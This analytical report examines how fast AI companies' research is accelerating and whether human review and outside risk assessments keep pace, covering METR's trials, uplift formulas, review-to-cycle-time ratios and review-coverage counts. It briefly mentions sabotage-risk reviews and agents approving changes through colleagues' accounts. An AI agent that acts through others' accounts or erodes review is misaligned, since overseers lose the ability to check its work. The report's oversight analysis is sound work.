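In February 2026 METR explained why it no longer trusted the second trial. Many developers had come to like AI so much that they refused to do half their work without it, so the trial lost the people who expected the most from AI. Of those who stayed, 30 to 50 percent told METR that they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20. Another completed none of the tasks for which METR had prohibited AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably drove some people away.

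These losses all make AI look less useful than it is, so METR considers the estimates a likely lower bound. The time measurements had also become unreliable, because developers who ran several agents at once, or worked on something else while an agent was busy, couldn't say how long a task had taken them. Some also told METR that the quality of their code, or the amount of testing and documentation, differed depending on whether they had used AI. A trial that times only the developer can therefore record a gain even if a colleague reviewing the code needs an extra hour to understand it.

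Comparing two AI models avoids the problem of participants refusing to work without AI. METR's pilot compared Fable 5 with Opus 4.6 and found a 1.8x gain. That gain is relative to Opus 4.6, so it excludes whatever Opus 4.6 already added over working without AI. To estimate the total, METR would have to link a series of such comparisons back to a group without AI, and the 2025 trial shows how hard that group has become to recruit.

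### Inferring uplift from output

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimated uplift from code output, which companies already record. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Code is only part of research, so Kwa asked how much more research an eightfold increase in code would produce if AI helped with nothing else.

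The simplest version uses a Cobb-Douglas function, a standard formula in economics for output that needs more than one input. If researchers spent a share β of their time on coding before AI, and their code output then rises by a factor M, the uplift U is:

U = M^β

With half the time spent on coding, this gives 8^0.5, or about 2.8x.

Kwa found that, given the eightfold increase in code, the estimated uplift depends little on how well more code can substitute for other work. If the two are poor substitutes, researchers would shift their time away from coding, so they could produce eight times the code only if AI had made each hour of coding about 23 times as productive. That would free enough time for other work to give an uplift of 2.75x. If the two are close substitutes, researchers would spend nearly all their time coding, so a 4.2-fold gain per hour would be enough to explain the increase,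 and the uplift would be 3.07x. The estimate fell to between 2.3x and 2.7x when Kwa assumed instead that AI speeds up important code less than unimportant code.

The weak point is the assumption that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. In METR's 2025 trial, developers who could use AI wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task. If Anthropic's code now takes 1.83 times as many lines to do the same work, Kwa's estimate drops to about 2x. Staff may also be producing barely useful code, such as code for a diagram of how a project's tasks depend on each other. Kwa settles on about 2.5x and notes that some colleagues at METR disagree.

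Reviewers have to read code or decide not to, even if it is wordy and barely useful to the research. Kwa also raises the possibility of a feedback loop in which people with very fast agents no longer have time to read any of the code, which then grows even longer.

### From uplift to progress

Greenblatt wanted to know what would follow if Anthropic's 4x were literally true in the strongest sense, with every employee doing everything four times faster. He estimates the effect on progress in two steps. The first covers the part of progress that comes from research, such as better algorithms. This takes both labour and computing power for experiments:

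research progress = (labour uplift)^0.55 × (growth in experiment computing)^0.45

If computing stays the same, a labour uplift of 4x gives 4^0.55, or about 2.15x. The second step allows for the fact that models also improve because companies train them with more computing power. Greenblatt attributes about a third of overall progress to this and assumes that AI does not speed it up:

overall progress = ⅔ × research progress + ⅓

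The result is about 1.75x. The same two steps convert the other estimates of uplift as follows:

| Labour uplift | Source of the figure | Research progress | Overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.55x | Redwood Research, own guess in spring 2026 | 1.3x | 1.2x |
| 2.8x | Kwa, simplest model | 1.8x | 1.5x |
| 4x | Anthropic staff, March 2026 | 2.1x | 1.8x |
| 5.3x | Uplift needed to double overall progress | 2.5x | 2x |
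| 12x | Anthropic staff, October 2026 | 3.9x | 2.9x |

Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling of progress as a threshold, and the company had argued in April that it was far from a doubling. It estimated that a doubling would require about ten times the uplift it observed, or about 40x if the observed uplift was 4x. By Greenblatt's formula, 5.3x would be enough, and he reads the AI Futures Project's model as requiring about 8x. He therefore thought that Anthropic should either defend its 4x figure and explain its arithmetic, or say that the poll mostly captured people's impressions, which he believed was the case. He guessed that the true uplift was 1.55x, and that well-informed employees would give a figure closer to 1.5x than to 4x.

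The exponents are guesses as well. Greenblatt considers 0.7 for labour and 0.3 for computing somewhat plausible, but also the reverse. A 4x uplift would speed up overall progress by 2.1x in the first case and 1.3x in the second. So even a perfect survey of staff productivity would leave a lot of uncertainty about how fast the models are improving.

### The slope of capability scores

Progress can also be measured directly from benchmark scores, rather than from researchers' reports of their own productivity. According to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines 37 benchmarks into one score. If a company's models used to gain 10 points a year on such an index and now gain 19, its progress speedup is 1.9x. Combining many benchmarks helps with saturation because harder tests can still show gains after models have nearly maxed out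 the easier ones.

METR applied this method to Anthropic in an assessment published on November 5, 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises how METR worked. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks on the assessment, from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing used for training, headcount and AI use. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR also used employee surveys. METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models. It took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly for data analysis.

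Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They said a figure nearer 1.3x or 3x would not surprise them. The public part of their evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

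The interval is narrower than the real uncertainty. As Brinsa explains, it allows for error in each model's score but not for the choice of models or the method of analysis. When METR tried other reasonable methods, its estimates ranged from 1.1x to 2.9x, and most of those methods fitted the data about equally well. This wider range, whose low end would mean almost no change, is therefore the better guide to what the scores can establish.

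The figure also depends on whose models METR counts, and it falls to 1.4x when models from all developers are included. METR suggests two possible reasons: Anthropic's earlier figures were understated, or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), adding recent unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7x to 1.9x. METR dated these models by when most Anthropic employees could use them, since a model can help with research long before the public hears of it. An outsider with only the release dates would have estimated a smaller speedup.

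AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, a broader claim than METR's finding. The benchmarks are increasingly saturated and consist of well-specified tasks, and METR is unsure how far the gains extend to other work. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Claude Mythos Preview, raises the possibility that Anthropic optimises more heavily for its internal benchmarks, which would inflate its scores relative to independent tests.

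A steeper slope can have causes other than AI assistance. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a pseudonymous blogger's running thread, points out in a post added after METR's report that OpenAI's slope also roughly doubled, in 2024. The usual explanation is large-scale training of models to reason. Nobody credited coding agents, which were not good enough at the time. Anthropic's slope did not change in 2024 but rose by about the same factor in late 2025. Each company has therefore sped up once, and Anthropic may simply have benefited from reasoning training later than OpenAI did.

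Growth in time horizons has sped up in a similar way. *METR Time Horizons* estimates that they grow about 10x a year, up from about 3x a year before 2024, which means they double about twice as often. This speedup, too, began before agents could have done much of the research. The analysis predicts that growth will slow again once reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts, takes up a sizable share of computing budgets.

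METR's data on unreleased models made a lasting change look more likely than a single jump. This doesn't show that AI assistance caused the change, because nostalgebraist also describes a lasting change, with a straight line before the break and a steeper one after it. If AI assistance is the cause, the line should keep getting steeper as better models speed up research further, whereas if the cause was a new training method, it should stay straight or flatten as the benefits run out. A year of scores is too little to distinguish between these explanations.

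### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80 percent, but calls that figure substantially uncertain. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and it thinks that factors other than AI probably mattered a good deal in late 2025. Readers can't check the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, as Bot Mutiny reports. METR adds that much of this evidence could be interpreted in more than one way. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share, and one of them told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

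METR disclosed other limits on its work. Anthropic could decline individual requests, and midway through the work Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety. One member of the METR team had received and turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises the redactions. These limits mean readers have to take more on trust, though they don't suggest that the estimate is wrong.

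*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) disputes the 80 percent and puts AI's share below half. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing used to train models, but researchers also need computing to test their ideas, and a company whose researchers have more ideas has a strong incentive to buy more of it. Under Greenblatt's formula, Anthropic would need a labour uplift of 5.3x to speed up research 2.5-fold with unchanged experiment computing, but only 2.5x if it had also increased that computing 2.5-fold.

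This disagreement is partly about how to assign credit. If Anthropic bought the extra computing because AI had made its researchers faster, AI is still an indirect cause of the progress that followed. The difference matters for regulation, and Tadepalli argues that his account favours limits on research computing. Reviewers get more experimental results to check under either account.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used METR's conclusions to estimate that AI is currently making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). Adding 1 to 80 percent of the 0.9 by which METR's slope exceeds 1 gives about the same number. Because the estimate is based on METR's report, it can't independently confirm it. It is more useful for showing how surprising the speedup was, since less than three months earlier, even under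 the group's most aggressive model, the chance of a speedup that large by November was less than 4 percent.

If AI has almost doubled the pace of progress, it must have increased researchers' productivity by considerably more. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) infers this increase from METR's result. For capabilities to improve twice as fast while training compute follows its previous trend, research must be perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, the uplift to labour must be about the square of that, or 4x to 9x. That uplift must then keep rising, because the easiest discoveries run out sooner. Cotra estimates that it is roughly 10x today and notes that this is close to the 12x from the Slack polls.

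The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because METR treated the polls as very loose evidence and Cotra says the 10x could be substantially too high or too low. Squaring an uncertain number makes it more uncertain. Greenblatt's formula implies that a 1.7x speedup in progress requires a labour uplift of only 3.7x, before allowing for discoveries getting harder. That is still more than twice his guess from the spring. Either uplift rose very quickly over the summer, or his guess was too low, or AI is responsible for less of the acceleration than METR thinks.

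### What a speedup does to review

Amdahl's law connects these figures to the people who check the work. If a share p of the work becomes s times faster, the whole becomes faster by:

speedup = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

Suppose a project takes 100 hours, of which 80 go to coding and running experiments, 10 to reviewing the results, and 10 to things like planning and meetings. If AI makes only the coding and experiments ten times faster, they take 8 hours and the whole project takes 28. The team is then about 3.6 times as fast as before (100 ÷ 28). Review still takes 10 hours, but its share of the total rises from 10 percent to about 36 percent.

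Further improvements in AI do little for this team. If the 8 hours shrank to nothing, the project would still take 20, and the speedup would be 5x. Half of the remaining time would be review, so anyone looking for a way to go faster would look there. A good way is to make review itself more efficient. If AI tools halved the time it takes without making it worse, a project would take 23 hours and review would be 22 percent of it. The other way is to do less of it. Assume that the team has 100 working hours a week:

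| | Projects per week | Review per project | Share of time spent on review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 1 | 10 hours | 10% |
| With AI, full review | 3.6 | 10 hours | 36% |
| With AI, review hours per week unchanged | 5 | 2 hours | 10% |
| With AI, no review | 5.6 | None | 0% |

The team in the third row still spends 10 hours a week on review, but those hours now cover five projects, so each gets a fifth of the review time. The team's measured speedup is 5x, compared with 3.6x for the team that checks everything properly. A high speedup can therefore be a sign of neglected review, at least until the missed errors start to slow the team down.

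In practice, people change their mix of work, although the example assumes it stays the same. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more ideas. Every extra experiment produces a result that someone may rely on, so the demand for review can grow faster than the arithmetic implies.

Progress speedup is a poor guide to how much reviewers have to read, because it leaves out most of the increase. Kwa estimated an uplift of about 2.8x from an eightfold rise in code, which by Greenblatt's formula speeds up overall progress by 1.5x. A manager who planned from the 1.5x figure would add 50% more reviewers while engineers were submitting eight times as much code. Progress speedup is more useful for judging how soon the next, more capable model will arrive and how long the company has to prepare its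 checks.

METR's 1.9x is good evidence that the pressure on reviewers has grown, but neither figure nor a benchmark score measures whether they are keeping up. Finding that out requires looking at how the 28 hours are spent.

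## Timing the research cycle against the time review takes

A review is most useful if it ends while people can still act on its findings. A company can check this by comparing its review time with its cycle time, the time one round of work takes. AI research has cycles of very different lengths, so reviewers may keep up with one and fall behind on another.

### Three clocks

The experiment loop goes from an idea to a tested result and takes hours or days. For each experiment, the company would log when a person or agent specified it, when the run started, when the result was ready, and when a person or agent first relied on the result, for example by planning the next experiment around it. Review time starts when the result is ready and ends when a person has checked the set-up and the conclusion. If an agent starts its next experiment a minute after the last one finished, it has relied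 on a result that no person has read.

Software for managing pull requests (proposed code changes) already records when each change is proposed and when it is merged into the shared code, along with comments and approvals. Review time starts when the change is ready for a reviewer and ends with the decision, so it includes any wait in a queue.

A model generation starts when researchers begin using a model in their own work and ends weeks or months later, when they begin using the successor it helped to build. The matching review is a risk assessment of the model by the company or an outside evaluator. Review time runs from when researchers begin using the model to when the assessment concludes. The log should also record the cut-off date for the evidence, because a review published in October may describe the models in use in July.

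The time between model generations is the slowest indicator, because nobody knows how long a generation lasts until its successor arrives, whereas an experiment log can show a change within days. METR (2026) similarly calls acceleration in capabilities intrinsically a lagging metric, because nobody can observe it until a finished model has the new capabilities.

### The ratio

The basic comparison is the same for each clock:

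ratio = review time ÷ cycle time

Suppose a company finishes a new model every 8 weeks, and assessing each one takes 12 weeks from the day it is ready. The ratio of review time to cycle time is then 1.5. By the time the assessment ends, researchers have been using the next model for four weeks, and the old model has already helped to build it. If the ratio is below one, the review ends before the next model is ready, but a ratio of 0.9 would leave less than a week to act on the findings.

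How much parallel reviews help depends on how the company runs them. The table gives each model's age, in weeks, when its assessment ends. Any figure above 8 means the model's successor has already arrived.

| | First model | Second model | Third model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One team assesses the models in turn | 12 | 16 | 20 |
| Two teams take alternate models | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Two teams, each starting six weeks before the model is ready | 6 | 6 | 6 |

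A second team stops the delay from growing, but every assessment still comes too late. To finish in time, reviewers have to start on early versions of the model or divide the work so that each assessment takes less time. If they start early and the model changes in its last weeks of training, they have to repeat some of the tests.

If work has to wait for approval, the ratio cannot exceed one, however overloaded the reviewers are, because the time from proposal to merge includes the review. Suppose a review takes 24 hours, and the author then needs 48 hours to make corrections and run tests. The ratio is 24 ÷ 72, or 0.33. If an agent does the corrections and tests in one hour, the ratio rises to 24 ÷ 25, or 0.96, although the reviewers are no slower than before. If the company then lets changes merge before people review them, the cycle takes one hour and the ratio rises to 24. A jump from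 just below one to far above it is therefore a sign that changes no longer wait for review.

A low ratio can also hide a shortage of reviewers. If an agent's experiment takes two hours and a person needs half an hour to check the result, the ratio is 0.25. It is still 0.25 when ten agents run such experiments side by side, but five results now arrive every hour and one person can check two. The number of people needed is:

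reviewers needed = experiments running at once × (checking time ÷ experiment time)

By this calculation, ten agents require 2.5 full-time reviewers. A company therefore needs to log both how many agents run at once and how long each experiment takes.

### OpenAI's throughput figures

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 6, 2026) gives some of these numbers for the company's own research organisation. Before June, its agents ran for less total time than its people worked. By mid-August, the organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* converts the August figure into 24.8 agent-hours per eight-hour human day and notes that this measures running time, not output, so it does not mean that an AI did three days of research in one.

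The figure does limit how closely researchers can watch their agents. A researcher who spent the whole working day watching agents would have about 19 minutes for each hour of agent time (480 minutes ÷ 24.8), and one who spent a quarter of the day would have less than five. Before June, the maximum was above 60 minutes. Some agent time needs no reading, such as time spent on dead ends that the agent abandons, but a threefold drop in a few months is large.

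Researchers also vary widely around the average. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at OpenAI's public prices, while a researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. A growing number ran four or more agents at once, counting subagents started by their agents. If review fails, it will probably fail first among these heavy users, so a company should calculate the ceiling for each team as well as for the whole organisation.

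In August, experiments per active experimenter reached their highest level since OpenAI began tracking them in January 2025. This measures throughput, which can rise without any change in cycle time. If a researcher goes from running two experiments at once to running six, and each still takes a week, they get three times as many results per week. The reviewer then has three times as much to check in the same amount of time before the next step.

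People still had to intervene often. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them, and sorted the tasks by how long a person would have needed. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. People were therefore monitoring the agents, but correcting an agent partway through a task is not the same as reviewing its output. A fall in the intervention rate would also be hard to interpret, because agents might need less help or researchers might have stopped checking. To distinguish between these explanations, OpenAI would have to compare the interventions with the errors that people found later.

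Researchers at OpenAI also ask each other for help less often. Several teams that held office hours for colleagues with broken experiments reported falling attendance, and one stopped holding them. OpenAI describes this as removing a bottleneck, which is probably true. But in those sessions a second person also looked at the experiment, and a count of formal reviews would not show that this now happens less often.

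OpenAI says that code and experiments are easy to count, but that how they relate to research progress is uncertain. It expects progress to grow more slowly than these counts because of bottlenecks such as computing power. The record number of experiments coincided with wider use of coding agents, but OpenAI's supply of computing had also grown a lot. Some agent use is missing from the data, and "researcher" includes everyone in the research organisation, including managers and people who build infrastructure. The success rates leave out tasks whose outcome was unclear. OpenAI doesn't report how long anyone took to check the results, so its data can't be used to calculate the ratio.

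The post reports that OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model on August 7 because of early evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent. Use by other models rose by 17.2 percent, which offset about 85 percent of the drop. These figures imply that total computing power used for reinforcement learning fell by only about 2 percent. Restricting one model can therefore leave reviewers with nearly as many experiments to check as before.

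### Intervals between public releases

Outsiders can look up when companies release models, even though they can't read the experiment logs. The table lists leading models from three companies since early 2025.

| Company | Model | Release or announcement | Time since the company's previous entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 | May 22, 2025 | |
| | Claude Opus 4.1 | August 5, 2025 | 75 days |
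| | Claude Opus 4.5 | November 24, 2025 | 111 days |
| | Claude Opus 4.6 | February 5, 2026 | 73 days |
| | Claude Mythos Preview | April 7, 2026 | 61 days |
| | Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | June 2026 | About 2 months |
| | Claude Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 | November 9, 2026 | About 5 months |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 | August 7, 2025 | |
| | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 19, 2025 | 104 days |
| | GPT-5.2 | December 11, 2025 | 22 days |
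| | GPT-5.3-Codex | February 5, 2026 | 56 days |
| | GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | About 9 months |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 25, 2025 | |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | November 18, 2025 | 238 days |
| | Gemini 4 Carbon | October 28, 2026 | 344 days |
| | Gemini 4 Neon | November 18, 2026 | 21 days |

The long gaps late in each list are not slowdowns, because other models came out during them: Mythos 5.1 in Anthropic's five-month gap, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's nine-month gap, and Gemini 4 Argon before Carbon. Anthropic's first four gaps, which have exact dates, average 80 days.

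### How late outside reviews arrive

METR has published several reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, and the table compares the dates of those reviews with Anthropic's release dates. The ratio is the model's age when the review appeared, divided by the time from the model's release to Anthropic's next entry in the list above.

| Subject and date of METR's review | Model's age | Time until the next model | Ratio |
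|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by Opus 4.1, October 28, 2025 | 84 days | 111 days | 0.8 |
| Sabotage by Opus 4.6, March 12, 2026 | 35 days | 61 days | 0.6 |
| Automated research by Opus 4.6, May 8, 2026 | 92 days | 61 days | 1.5 |

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) also covered the older Opus 4, but it was published four weeks before Opus 4.5 came out. METR's March review (2026) was faster still, appearing 29 days after the version of Anthropic's report that it examined. An outside review can therefore fit within a two-month model generation.

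Mythos Preview had already been out for a month when the May review of automated research appeared, and METR says in its updated version that the review does not apply to that model. The delay did benefit the review by letting METR use evidence that emerged after Opus 4.6 came out. Without that evidence, METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low.

The August 2026 report covers Anthropic's models as of July 15, and Anthropic published it on August 14. *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns*, from SiliconANGLE (2026), says the report is 186 pages long and that such reports come out every three to six months. With top models about 80 days apart, reports at that pace would miss some of them even if METR reviewed each report overnight. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, remarks that a one-month lag before publication would have seemed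 fine a year earlier but now seems long.

The first outside review appeared on October 20, 97 days after the cut-off. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their work as relatively lightweight and say they relied only on the internal version of the report. Reading and analysis therefore probably account for only part of the 67 days between Anthropic's publication and theirs. Anthropic could veto or redact the review before publication, and METR made minor changes after Anthropic commented. Without the date METR finished its draft, outsiders can't tell how much of the delay was analysis rather than waiting.

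METR's review of the report's section on automated research followed on November 5, 113 days after the cut-off. On the same day, METR published its separate assessment of how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating. The work on that assessment took eleven weeks and ended on October 29, only a week before publication. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 four days after METR published the two documents.

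The new release undermined the acceleration assessment less than it would have undermined a review of a single model, because a trend estimate remains useful when one more model appears. But the trend itself is a problem for slow assessments. If Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast as before, they now improve about as much in 11 weeks as they used to in 22. Lorica adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. If research cycles get shorter, a review that still takes 11 weeks will fall further behind.

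Evaluators have several ways to keep their reviews from falling behind new models. They can test a model before it comes out, as METR (2025) did with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, so that the first results are ready on release day. They can also assess the company as a whole, which METR said in the same progress report that it planned to do. An assessment of a company's monitoring and security still applies when a new model arrives, though it may not if that model is much better at getting around those measures.

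A review can also be written to cover later models. Anthropic's summer 2025 report argued that its conclusions would apply to future models within a stated scope. This works while progress is gradual, and reviewers then only have to check whether a new model falls within that scope. It works much less well after a jump like Mythos Preview.

The most direct answer is to keep evaluators inside the company all the time. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a METR team had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. Such a team can start reviewing before a report is finished. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess, but a permanent team may still come to share the company's assumptions, a risk that is smaller with a short visit. It is too early to say how much time the arrangement saves.

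### Why release dates mislead

The ratios above depend on public releases, which are a poor proxy for model generations, partly because companies sell several variants of the same model. Anthropic (2026) describes Mythos 5 and Fable 5 as two configurations of one new model, so counting them separately would count one generation twice. Opus 4.7 came out nine days after Mythos Preview was announced, but it was weaker, so that gap should not be counted as the length of a generation.

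Whether a ratio is above or below one can depend on which model counts as the successor. Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5, which was cheaper than Opus 4.1 and better at coding, on September 29, 2025. If Sonnet 4.5 counts as the successor to Opus 4.1, the generation lasted 55 days instead of 111, and the ratio for METR's October review rises from 0.8 to 1.5.

Companies also release models in stages. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April but did not offer it to the general public, so a list of general releases would omit it or date it too late. Staff usually get a model before customers do. METR's review on November 5 may have come four days before the next public model, but Anthropic's researchers had presumably been using that model, or an early version of it, for some time. The ratio was therefore probably above one if measured by when staff got the model.

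Some models never reach the public. *Anthropic sees AI risks rising*, by Axios (2026), reports that Anthropic had no plans to release an internal system called Model 2, which appeared to be stronger than Mythos. On a test of how well a model could replace Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8 percent and Mythos 5 scored 50.3 percent, according to Mowshowitz. A timeline of public releases would therefore omit the model that could do most to speed up research, and would show a gap over the summer between Mythos 5 and its successors even though Anthropic had already built something stronger.

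Release dates also don't show whether one model helped build the next. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview attributes the gains it could identify to human research, done without significant help from the models available at the time. The 61 days between the releases of Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview therefore don't measure how long Opus 4.6 needed to help produce a successor, which is the interval that would shrink if AI began to accelerate its own development.

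### The internal dates that would replace them

To measure generations properly, a company would record these dates for every model, released or not:

- when researchers first used any version of it in their work
- when most of the staff could use it, which is the date METR chose for its own analysis
- when training of the successor started, and which models did most of the research for it
- when the company's own review of the model started and ended
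- when an outside evaluator received the evidence, finished a draft and published

The date of first internal use matters most for safety, because from that day a model can write code and run experiments inside the company. Only a review done before internal use ends before the model has affected anything. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a section on such a process. If a company required this review for every model, it would delay internal use, and anyone with the dates could check whether the company was shortening its reviews as models arrived faster.

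Most of this would be easy to collect. An appendix to Anthropic's February 2026 risk report already lists all Claude models in order of release date, and the date of first internal use could be added as another column. If companies object that competitors could use the dates to see how fast they are moving, they could instead give the dates to an outside evaluator, who would publish only the ratio. A ratio of 1.5 could mean a 12-week review of an 8-week generation or a 24-week review of a 16-week one, so the ratio alone wouldn't reveal either length.

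## Counting reviewed and unreviewed changes

A company can finish all its reviews on time and still leave most of its changes unreviewed. To find out, someone has to count how many changes a person examined and how many no one did. These counts give review coverage, which is the share of changes reviewed, and the ratio of reviewed to unreviewed changes. The ratio moves more visibly when coverage is high. If coverage falls from 95 to 90 percent, the ratio drops from 19 to 9, and the number of unreviewed changes in the same total doubles.

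### How much there is to read

Anthropic reported an eightfold rise in code per engineer for the second quarter of 2026. Infobae reported in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...* (2026) that code per engineer reached over 45 times the 2024 level in the third quarter, according to the company's filing to go public. If the two figures are comparable, output per engineer rose more than fivefold between the two quarters. An engineer who spent half an hour a day reading colleagues' code in 2024 would need four hours a day to read eight times as much at the same pace, and 22 and a half hours to read 45 times as much.

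The AI-written share of Anthropic's code also rose, from more than 80 percent in May to more than 90 percent in September. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, note that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all put their share at 75 percent or more. This share doesn't measure how much of the code anyone read. It also has little room left to rise, while the volume of code can keep growing.

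For research as a whole, Anthropic rates Claude's part on a scale from Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) borrows its approach from O\*NET, a database of American jobs that economists use to track automation. It divides AI research into more than sixty tasks and gives each a rating from 0 to 5:

| Rating | What AI does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Not used | Nothing useful | Everything |
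| 1. Marginal | Occasional lookups, brainstorming or polishing | The same work as before |
| 2. Assists | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Mostly drives, and reviews everything |
| 3. Collaborates | Large chunks, under close direction | Makes the decisions and joins the pieces |
| 4. Leads | Most of the task, from a high-level request | Supervises, corrects course and approves the output |
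| 5. Autonomous | The whole task | Little or nothing |

"Assists" is the only level defined as having a person review everything. Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February, and Bodkin and colleagues add that it collaborated or did more in over 90 percent. So for more than nine tenths of the work, the rating doesn't show whether anyone reviewed all of it. Where Claude leads, a person still has to approve the output, but as Bodkin and colleagues point out, people can approve work they don't understand. Epoch AI calls its ratings "quite subjective", and a different rater might well move some tasks up or down a level.

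### Choosing what to count

Pull requests are the easiest unit to count because the software that manages them logs every one. But their size varies, and AI has made them longer. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that over one year, the number of diffs (Meta's word for pull requests) per developer per month rose 51 percent, and the number of significant lines in the average diff landed by a person rose 106 percent. Multiplying the two (1.51 × 2.06) gives about 3.1 times as much code per developer, a much larger increase than counting diffs alone would show.

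Counting lines accounts for the size of each change but can misrepresent how much review it needs. An automatic renaming can touch thousands of lines that nobody needs to read closely. Changing the learning rate, which controls how strongly each training step adjusts the model, takes one line and can ruin an expensive training run.

Experiments need a different rule because agents may start hundreds of runs that lead nowhere. It makes sense to count only the results that a person or agent went on to use. If agents ran 200 experiments and built on 20 of the results, and a person checked 15 of those 20, coverage is 75 percent. Dividing by all 200 runs would give 7.5 percent and greatly exaggerate the gap in review.

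The choice of unit can change the answer completely. Suppose a research team merges 1,000 changes in a week and gives each kind a weight for the damage a mistake could do:

| Kind of change | Number | Lines in each | Reviewed by a person | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine code edits | 900 | 100 | 810 | 1 |
| Large features written by agents | 90 | 2,000 | 27 | 5 |
| Changes to a training recipe | 10 | 20 | 4 | 100 |

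Coverage is 84 percent by number of changes and 50 percent by lines. To weight it by consequence, the team uses this formula:

weighted coverage = total weight of reviewed changes ÷ total weight of all changes

Weighted coverage is 57 percent (1,345 ÷ 2,350). For the training recipe alone, where mistakes do the most harm, it is 40 percent. The weights are guesses, and a team under pressure could choose ones that make its coverage look higher, so teams should report each row as well as the weighted total.

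Meta estimates the risk of a change from data, using a model called Diff Risk Score that predicts how likely the change is to cause a production incident, such as an outage. Adams and colleagues give the example of flagging 10 percent of changes and catching 60 percent of those that cause incidents. If people reviewed only the flagged changes, coverage would be 10 percent of all changes but 60 percent of the changes that cause incidents. This works for a product that visibly breaks, but it would work less well for research. A flawed comparison between two training methods doesn't cause an outage, so a model trained on outages would be unlikely to flag it.

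Pull requests may also go out of use. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026) reviews 50 documents on how coding agents are changing the way projects accept work, including proposals to extend, replace or bypass the pull request. Nearly half the documents come from vendors, so the collection is poor evidence of what most projects will do. Still, a company that wants comparable figures over several years needs to count something that doesn't depend on one piece of software. Bodkin and colleagues suggest counting contributions. A contribution is a piece of work that someone is accountable for and that changes the company's products or beliefs. It may contain many pull requests or hundreds of agent runs. Some checks already take place at this level. Anthropic, for example, uses Claude to examine the design documents of new projects for security risks.

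### Deciding what counts as a review

Bodkin and colleagues count a merged pull request as reviewed if a human account other than the author's formally reviewed it within eight weeks of its creation. Each part of this definition needs care once agents write the code.

When an engineer asks an agent for a change, reads the result and approves it, it is no longer obvious who the author is. The change counts as covered if the log lists the agent as the author, because the engineer is then an independent reviewer, but not if it lists the engineer, because nobody else has looked at it. Listing the agent inflates coverage, since a reviewed change used to mean that two people knew the code, and here only one does. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a study by Duma and colleagues, who found that people involved in AI-written pull requests are often steering the agent instead of reviewing its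 code independently.

An approval from a person's account doesn't guarantee that a person read the change. *Who Approved This?* (2026) examines a financial technology startup where agents acted through their colleagues' accounts. It also notes that GitHub's reviewer agent can approve changes, while Anthropic's review agents only comment. Even when a person did approve a change, the approval may apply to an older version of the code, because GitHub cancels approvals after later edits only if the project has turned that protection on.

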